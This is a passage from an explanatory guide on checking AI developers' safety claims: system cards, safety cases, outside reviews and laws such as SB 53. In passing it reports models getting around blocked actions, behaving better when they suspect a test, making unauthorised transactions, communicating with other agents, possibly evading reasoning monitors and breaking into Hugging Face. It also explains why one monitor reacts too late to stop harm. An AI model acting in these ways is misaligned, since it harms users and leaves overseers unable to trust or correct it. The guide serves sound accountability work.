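4. Name who must act for the claim to stay true, and what happens if they don't. Individuals who want Astra's less restricted hacking abilities must turn on extra account security, and those who don't bother get the standard version, so neglect does no harm. OpenAI also lets businesses label each request with the end user who made it, which helps OpenAI act against one abuser instead of a whole company. But a business can leave the label out, and then OpenAI loses that ability.

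5. Match the claim to its evidence. OpenAI describes the card's account of its safeguards as a summary of an internal report, which informed its decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It withheld some details because attackers could use them. That is a reasonable excuse, but it leaves the reader unable to check the decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a developer mention evidence that nobody outside can examine, even in confidence, but not use it to justify a release. They would give more weight to evidence that independent reviewers had seen privately.

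6. Ask what result would have refuted the claim. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign of dangerous ability. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions, and counting those refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which was the cautious choice. A developer that published only the 63% could have reported that its model was safely below the threshold, so readers need both the threshold and the scoring rule.

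7. Compare the text with earlier versions. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that a test without failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores that came from a misconfigured test. It also published results from updated alignment tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 7.3% of runs, up from 5% in the original test. Anyone who quotes the card should give the date of the version they read.

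8. Rewrite the claim at the strength the evidence supports. For biology, "significantly more robust" could become: "In tests by the research group SecureBio, Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol." A reader can see from this version that about one request in six still got an answer, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in how dangerous they are. The improvement also had a cost, since Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests and Sol had allowed 99%.

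Listing every claim in a long card could take days, so a reader with an hour can start with the claims that would change a decision, such as whether to connect an agent to a payroll system.

### Warning signs in the wording

Passive phrases can leave out who is responsible for reducing a risk. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google promised plans to ensure that severe risks "are adequately mitigated" when models reach dangerous levels. The phrase omits who mitigates them, which could be Google's engineers, a business customer or the user, and the answer affects the grade. A reader can check for this by adding "by" after the verb and looking in the document for a name to complete the phrase. If the document supplies no name, the claim is incomplete.

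"Adequately" is a warning sign, as is "sufficiently minimized", which OpenAI uses in its framework. If a reader cannot tell whether the term would still apply to a risk ten times as large as the developer thought, the developer has not defined it well enough to test.

Verb tenses can make unfinished work look finished. On 1 September 2026, two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote in the present tense that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In the same post, it wrote that it was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming", which could have changed that conclusion. By the time it published the card, OpenAI had found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and had added protections against them. It does not say when it found the jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell whether it knew about them on 1 September.

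An earlier announcement about Astra was clearer about which measures existed and which were planned. OpenAI wrote that it had "implemented universal monitoring" and that it "will work" with government agencies to test the model. Someone summarising the announcement could easily lose that distinction by writing that monitoring and government testing protect Astra.

Another sign of overclaiming is evidence from a different model. OpenAI did not run its tests for the most dangerous level of biological ability on GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the comparison is reassuring only if the stronger model was safely below the threshold.

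Developers also like to compare a new model with their previous one. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in workplace software. In tests with the default instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused harm in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%. The comparison is accurate, but a company deciding whether to let Astra handle purchases would care more about the 4.3% of cases with an unauthorised transaction. OpenAI made these tests deliberately tricky, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. OpenAI also writes that the approval instructions reduced harm further. That was true overall (from 3.4% to 3.0%), but data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

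### What these signs miss

A document can avoid all these phrases and still be wrong. Anthropic's February account of who could use its models without biological safeguards was specific and gave numbers, but it omitted about 50,000 people. Conversely, scientists often leave out who did something because it is obvious, and this doesn't make their results less reliable. The signs are only a reason to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

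Cautious wording can mislead as well. OpenAI warns that Astra's misalignment monitor "may miss misaligned behavior". That would be true whether the monitor missed 1% or 60% of it, so the warning doesn't help a customer decide how much to rely on the monitor. If a developer attaches "may" and "could" to everything, readers can't tell serious doubts from routine ones.

Counting only false claims would make a vague developer look more honest than a precise one. A single good test can disprove a reported 99% block rate, but almost no evidence could contradict "our safeguards help keep people safe." A reviewer can make the count fairer by separately listing claims that no result could refute and treating a large number of them as a fault.

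Companies can also edit out the warning signs without doing any more testing. Those edits would still help readers a little, because a sentence that names the responsible person and the date is easier to check later.

### Safety cases and the search for defeaters

In most system cards, readers have to work out for themselves how the test results lead to the verdict. In a safety case, the developer is supposed to write that reasoning down. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. British nuclear engineers formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later used it.

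In the example of the AI agent that might delete a company's customer records, the developer claims that the agent cannot delete them. The developer's argument is that the records can be deleted only through the database or the backup tool, and the agent can use neither. The evidence is the permission settings for both systems and a log of failed attempts.

Engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. The agent might find an employee's saved password, which would be a third way in. The attempts might have failed because the database was offline that day. Or the developer might have tested last month's version of the agent. Running the same test another hundred times would not rule out any of these. For each defeater, the developer either gives evidence that rules it out or records it as unresolved.

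OpenAI dealt with a defeater in this way for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra. It simulated 50,319 coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour by the new model 42 times, compared with 66 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of 36%. However, the new model's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for the old one, so it might have behaved better only because it thought it was being tested. OpenAI therefore excluded every task in which either model, or Astra, had shown such signs, and the drop was still about 37%. This weakens the defeater but doesn't eliminate it, because a model could suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

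### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe.

BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to help the Ministry of Defence find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

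At a meeting with its customer in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work, but it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The ministry's team did not read the reports closely, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without reading them properly either. Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as a way to document that belief.

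Counting the open hazards would have shown that the safety case was unfinished. A reader can check a system card the same way by searching for phrases such as "we are developing" and "we will continue", listing the work that remains, and seeing whether the summary mentions it.

In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI discloses that its agents sometimes communicated with other agents working for the same user, and that none of its published measurements cover this behaviour. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this open hazard, but the seven-point overview at the start of the card does not mention it. The hazard may be too minor to belong there, but someone who reads only the overview cannot judge that.

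### Safety cases written at the end

Similar problems could affect safety cases for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises recent research on them from the perspective of traditional safety engineering. Its main objection is that AI researchers mostly propose writing the argument once the model exists, to justify releasing it. Aircraft engineers test engines by firing birds at them, but testing is only one part of their argument that an aircraft is safe, which rests on decisions they made throughout its design.

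What a safety case can change depends on when the developer starts it. A developer that starts before training might leave certain biology papers out of the training data. If it starts a week before release, its staff have a finished model, a launch date and a strong incentive to find reasons why the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues warn that a late start could produce "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to approve a decision they have already made.

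A safety document can also leave gaps in its reasoning. One published example supports the claim that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence and gives no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking exercises, the missing argument is that a dangerous model would have passed them. Unless the document states that argument, reviewers can't look for its defeaters (reasons to doubt it).

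Some people in AI safety doubt that safety cases are worth using. According to Feakins and colleagues, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides therefore object to choosing a conclusion first and then writing a document to support it. Feakins and colleagues mainly examined research papers, including sketches of possible safety cases, so their criticism does not establish that any company's internal safety case is poor.

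OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 partly address the objection about timing. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. Full safety cases remain a goal for OpenAI, so a reader should not assume that a document following the guidelines is a full safety case.

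### Scoring whole documents

Researchers have also tried to score documents with checklists. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes questions such as whether a developer reports the number of test items, the scores of human experts and the results that would change its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

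For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the criterion in full or in part, but no report came close to meeting 16 for any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The three companies met none of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. For example, none printed a sample question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have overturned its overall conclusion.

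Reed and colleagues also showed how much a missing detail can matter. When they added human experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although on one of them the experts had taken a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. On a harder version, which required picking every correct answer instead of just one, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version was probably too easy to show the difference.

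These results are from spring 2025, and reporting has since improved in some ways. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives a threshold for each of its four tests of laboratory skill and reports that Astra exceeded three of them. Including this information in its earlier reports would have addressed one of the main complaints about them.

Audit cards are a broader checklist that covers the people who ran a test as well as the test itself. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers on nine items, each from 0 (no information) to 2 (a comprehensive account).

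| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What assumptions they made | 0.56 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| All nine items | 0.86 |

The lowest scores are for the facts a reader needs to judge whether the testers were independent and had a fair chance of finding a problem. Company policy does not seem to explain all the variation, since four Google documents scored 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thorough a report's explanations were, so a report stating that nobody had reviewed it, and why, would get full marks for that item.

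A checklist also cannot show whether the parts of a document's argument fit together. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a decision to release the model. Meta's Muse Spark report did well because Meta described the risk before safeguards separately from the risk that remained after them. Sometimes the reasoning is in another document. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached no critical level, but readers need a separate report to learn what the levels are and how Google tested for them.

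### What medicine found, and whether raters agree

Medical researchers have been comparing conclusions with results for longer than AI researchers have. They use the word "spin" for writing that makes a treatment look beneficial when the trial's main result did not show a benefit. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 such trials and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and 50% of the full papers, and in 18% of the titles. Busy doctors read the abstract, much as busy customers read the overview of a system card.

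Spin is easier to identify in medicine because researchers usually name a trial's main outcome in advance, so a rater can check the conclusion against that result. AI developers seldom name a decisive test in advance, so a rater first has to decide which of dozens of results the conclusion depends on, and two careful raters may choose differently.

How often raters agree is therefore important. For most of the tests in the STREAM comparison, two analysts scored the report separately and then resolved disagreements with a third, by majority vote if necessary. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's report. Reed and colleagues published their reasons and invited the companies to object, but did not report how often the two analysts agreed before the discussion. The raters had helped to write the standard, so outsiders might find it harder to apply. Nobody has yet measured whether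 two outsiders following the eight steps above would reach the same verdicts.

Such a test would be cheap, but the raw percentage of agreement can flatter a method. Suppose two readers each check 100 claims, each accept 80, and reach the same verdict on 80. They would have agreed on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

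κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these readers agree much less than "80%" suggests. Until somebody runs this kind of test, a reader's inventory is best treated as a list of questions for the developer, with reasons that others can dispute.

### A worked example: monitoring Astra

OpenAI writes in the overview of the Astra card that it has added "misalignment monitoring to all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". This means that whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses a tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, another system checks whether Astra is doing something it should not. The table applies the eight steps to this claim, using OpenAI's detailed description later in the card and its post from 1 September.

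| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | The monitor covers every external request in which Astra uses a tool. OpenAI makes separate claims that monitoring adds protection and that the system resembles its internal one. |
| Note the scope | Astra only, for users outside OpenAI, as of 3 September 2026. The danger is Astra exceeding its instructions. Other safeguards deal with malicious users. |
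| Choose a grade | Reduced by an operator-dependent mitigation. |
| Name who must act | OpenAI has to run and adjust the monitor. In some products, users decide whether a paused task is safe to resume. Business customers can receive alerts, but their staff have to read them. |
| Match the evidence | OpenAI describes how the monitor works. The description does not include the share of requests it checks or the share of harmful actions it stops in time. |
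| Ask what would refute it | A single external request in which Astra used a tool and the monitor did not check it. |
| Compare versions | On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the system would "automatically stop potentially unauthorized activity". In the card, it can pause or end a conversation after detecting a potentially serious problem, but not on every route. |
| Rewrite | "We monitor Astra in ChatGPT, Codex and our Responses interface, but not in our Chat Completions interface. The monitor can miss problems or react after the harm, and it cannot pause some requests. In tests it stopped __% of harmful actions in time." |

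The blank in the last row marks the evidence OpenAI would need to add. A reader who cannot fill in a number should leave it blank instead of guessing.

Whether "all" is accurate depends on how Astra works in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces other companies' software can use to access it. OpenAI explains that it left the monitor out there because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time on that interface. The overview's claim is false if Astra can still use tools there without reasoning, but correct if it cannot use tools there at all. The card does not include this information, though OpenAI could add it in one sentence.

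The promise to stop unauthorised activity was too strong in either case. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold actions until it has checked them. If Astra deletes a folder in one second and the monitor takes five to react, the folder is gone. Some requests also reach OpenAI with nothing linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. OpenAI also acknowledges in the overview that models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when instructed to.

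OpenAI itself published almost every qualification in the rewritten claim, about nine sections after the overview. A software company that read only the overview might decide it didn't need its own check on what Astra does to customers' files.

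## Outside reviewers and legal penalties

Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could fill in the blank in the rewritten claim about Astra's monitor. Outsiders also can't count the requests that skip a filter, read the original answers to a staff survey, or see what a company cut from a report before publishing it. Employees can see much of this, and California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report a serious danger. Everyone else needs the company's permission or a legal power to demand the information.

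### The terms of METR's reviews

When Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it showed METR all the text it had redacted from the public version of its report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic says it redacts text from such reports if publishing it might directly increase the risk of misuse, or might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. The second reason relies heavily on the judgment of a company with a commercial interest, so it helps if a reviewer can read the redacted text.

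METR's review of the February 2026 section on automated research took about seven weeks. Anthropic gave METR a private supplement, which included the survey questions and an internal review of the report, and let it question staff in a shared chat channel. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could tell readers about any redactions. Anthropic could also veto the whole review because the two were still piloting the process. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of its own report.

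A veto can distort what the public learns even if every published review is honest. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three harshest, readers would see seven favorable ones and might think the reviewers all agreed. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. It also let METR publish the finding that its evidence was inadequate. But a veto can influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they may soften a sentence to keep weeks of work from being blocked.

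Anthropic had a veto over a review of the misalignment section in its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

The terms changed in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to a Japanese news report, the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

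| METR's review | Evidence from Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, completed April 2026 | Private supplement and answers to questions | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

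Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR runs on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It also needs a company's cooperation to do this kind of review. A reviewer that the company could exclude from future reviews has some reason to soften its criticism. After the 2025 pilot, METR cautioned that its methods would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review.

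### Conclusions without the evidence

In its November study, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted the confidential details because it thought they could help its competitors move faster.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table helps, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. They would have had to take much less on trust if METR had redacted a single measurement and reported what it implied.

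Legislators have not been able to obtain the redacted information either. On 27 November, House of Commons business committee chair Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to give the committee the missing information. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

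Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a company doubled its pace of progress might help competitors do the same, which could increase the danger METR was studying. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a competitor.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She works at METR but was giving her own views. She writes that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which are seldom detailed enough for them to copy a method and test it. Publishing evidence also brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development, and it lets the public judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only their verdicts, a company could hire a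 friendly evaluator and few people would know.

Cotra concedes that some redactions are unavoidable. How much a reviewer has to hide depends on the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the dangers of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

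A legislature could also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz was grateful to Anthropic for allowing the November study and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but he supported journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could let elected officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. But the officials would need technical staff to interpret it, and companies might become less willing to let reviewers in or to write down their doubts.

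### A review by Claude

Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's own models, also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, which took it 24 minutes. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

The review opened with a conflict of interest, "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

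- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

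The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It wrote that, with more time, the first two would have deserved more detail.

The criticisms are more useful than the praise. People at Anthropic could check them against the company's records, and neither the company nor its model had an obvious reason to invent them. The praise is weak evidence because Anthropic trained the reviewer, Mythos 5, and chose its question, and the section was about whether models like Mythos 5 could be trusted. Mythos 5 could have written the same favorable review if it were hiding dangerous aims, and it might have missed the same problems as Anthropic's monitor models if it shared a blind spot with them.

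A model can read far more internal material than a small team can in the same time. Its review would be more convincing if an outside organisation chose the question, ran a competing company's model on the same files and planted a few false statements to see whether the model found them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not asked for one.

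### What the laws prohibit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

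The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, roughly as a danger that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about biological weapons could involve such a risk. A claim that an AI browser never makes unwanted purchases almost certainly would not, although ordinary laws against deceptive advertising might cover it.

The law also covers fewer overclaims than a careful reader would find, because an overclaim can still be true. Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research in February had poor support, but METR agreed with it. Such a statement would be unlawful only if it misled people in some other way, for instance about how strong the evidence was.

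Anthropic's February statement about its biological safeguards is a harder case, because it gave readers a false impression of who could use the models without those safeguards. Anthropic may well have believed the statement, but the exception also requires that the statement was reasonable. A court would probably ask why the company had tested the safeguards on three platforms but not on its contractors' platforms. A developer that records what it checked, and when, could more easily rely on the exception.

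A regulator would also need to see evidence that the public cannot. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Large developers must also regularly give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government ways to verify what they report. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

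One gap in SB 53 is its threshold for mandatory reporting. California said that the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face did not meet it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake and would have preferred his broader 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed.

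New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has its own system.

| Law | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lawsuits over false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
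| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Confidential reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office | The Act's duties for these models are in force, and signing the code is voluntary |

The source for the New York penalties is Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the act. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits as the first that any US state has required of these companies. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor will learn much more by counting the requests that skipped a company's filters than by confirming that the company has a policy on filters.

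Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) must give the AI Office a report before releasing one of the most powerful models. In it, they must justify their view that the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests for information.

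### The complaint against OpenAI

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking that rule at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each.

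OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. It instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project points out has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told reporters it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. California's attorney general appears to have taken no public action over the complaint.

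If the allegation is correct, OpenAI failed to publish a conclusion it had promised to draw, which is different from overclaiming. It had published some relevant evidence, such as tests of whether Astra exceeded its instructions. An investigator would have to weigh the evidence to check an overclaim, but can check this complaint by reading the promise, looking for the tiers and deciding whether OpenAI's other assessments could count as a substitute.

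Omissions and overclaims also have different remedies. OpenAI could quickly fix the omission by publishing "loss of control: tier one", but if it had no good evidence for that tier, it would have replaced a missing assessment with an overclaim. SB 53's good-faith exception applies to false or misleading statements, not to a failure to publish a required document, so a company that honestly forgot to publish one would need a different defence.

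### What companies tell investors

US securities law is much harsher on false statements. A company that sells shares to the public has to file a registration statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if that document contains an important false statement or omits a fact that readers need to avoid being misled. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. If 100 million shares each lost $10 because of one false statement, investors could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

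A registration statement also has to be accurate when it takes effect, so a company must amend it if the facts change before then. Anthropic's August risk report, by contrast, described the company's models as of 15 July, and anyone reading it in October got the July assessment. In two amendments to its registration statement, Anthropic went from warning investors that it might overlook an acceleration in its research to declaring that its threshold had been met, a much stronger message than the one in its August report.

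Liability could explain part of that difference. US courts have allowed lawsuits over warnings that something "could" happen when it already had. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, which had left its risk warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data (*In re Alphabet*). But the evidence was also changing in autumn 2026, and METR published its review between Anthropic's two amendments. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much its lawyers contributed to the difference.

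Investor filings have the opposite bias from safety documents. Shareholders sue over dangers that a company failed to mention, and seldom over unnecessary warnings, so lawyers add every warning they can think of. If a company warns investors about a risk that it calls "very low" in its safety report, a reader can reasonably ask for the evidence behind both statements, but the discrepancy alone doesn't show that the filing is right and the safety report is wrong.

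### Whether penalties make statements vaguer

A lawyer trying to protect an AI developer from fines under SB 53 might advise it to make fewer specific claims. "Our filter checks every request and blocks 99% of attacks" would be false if the filter skipped some requests or blocked fewer attacks than stated. "We use a range of safeguards to reduce risk" would remain true even if the filter were off for most users. The vaguer sentence could describe the same system without exposing the company to a fine, but it wouldn't help a customer.

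California's fines are probably too small to have much effect by themselves. The smallest company that could be fined has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of that. Bad publicity and investor lawsuits are likely to matter more. Many statements were already vague before the law took effect, and Cotra considers companies' current claims about loss of control too imprecise to verify or disprove.

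The duty to follow a published framework could have a similar effect. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them. A promise to "consider" assigning a risk tier is much harder to break than a promise to assign one to every model. Stelling and colleagues point out that legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold companies accountable, which makes vague wording more of a problem than it was when the frameworks were voluntary.

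Regulators can counter this by requiring specific information. If a developer claims that a filter protects its users, a rule could require the developer to state what share of requests the filter checked, who attacked it and when, and how often they succeeded. Leaving out the share would then be a violation in itself, so vague wording would no longer be the safe choice. Developers who object that some of these figures help attackers could give those figures to the regulator privately, as the EU code allows, and publish the rest.

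### Protecting companies that correct themselves

Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for its mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one of its statements is false, and that a thorough search would find the error. Outsiders would find only 5% of such errors. If every error that came to light led to a $1 million fine, the expected fines would be:

search and report: 0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

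don't search: 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $5,000

A company that cared only about fines would leave the error alone. If the law waived the fine for errors that companies reported themselves, the company could avoid the $5,000 average fine by searching. It would still have to pay for the search, so a waiver might not be enough without larger fines or a duty to check.

Companies already face public criticism for being candid. Casar based much of his criticism of Anthropic on what the company had told him, calling its disclosures "troubling on its own terms". A member of Congress should be free to do that, but a competitor that had never searched its transcripts would have given him less to criticise. thezvi, by contrast, credited Anthropic for disclosing more than it had to. The balance between these reactions will affect how much the next company publishes.

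In the United States, pilots can avoid penalties for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule could protect AI developers from penalties for a false safety statement if they did not know it was false when they made it and corrected it within, say, 30 days of discovering the error.

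SB 53's exception already protects a reasonable mistake, whether or not the company later corrects it. A safe harbour for corrections would also protect a careless mistake if the company corrected it. The risk is that companies would publish confident claims at launch, when customers are paying attention, and quietly correct them a few months later. To prevent that, the law could require a correction to be as prominent as the original claim, and could withdraw the protection if a company made the same kind of mistake again. It could also refuse protection when an outsider had already reported the error to the company. Under that last rule, Anthropic would have qualified for protection over the gap on its feedback platforms if it found that gap itself, but not over the contractors' stolen access, which it learned about from a tip.
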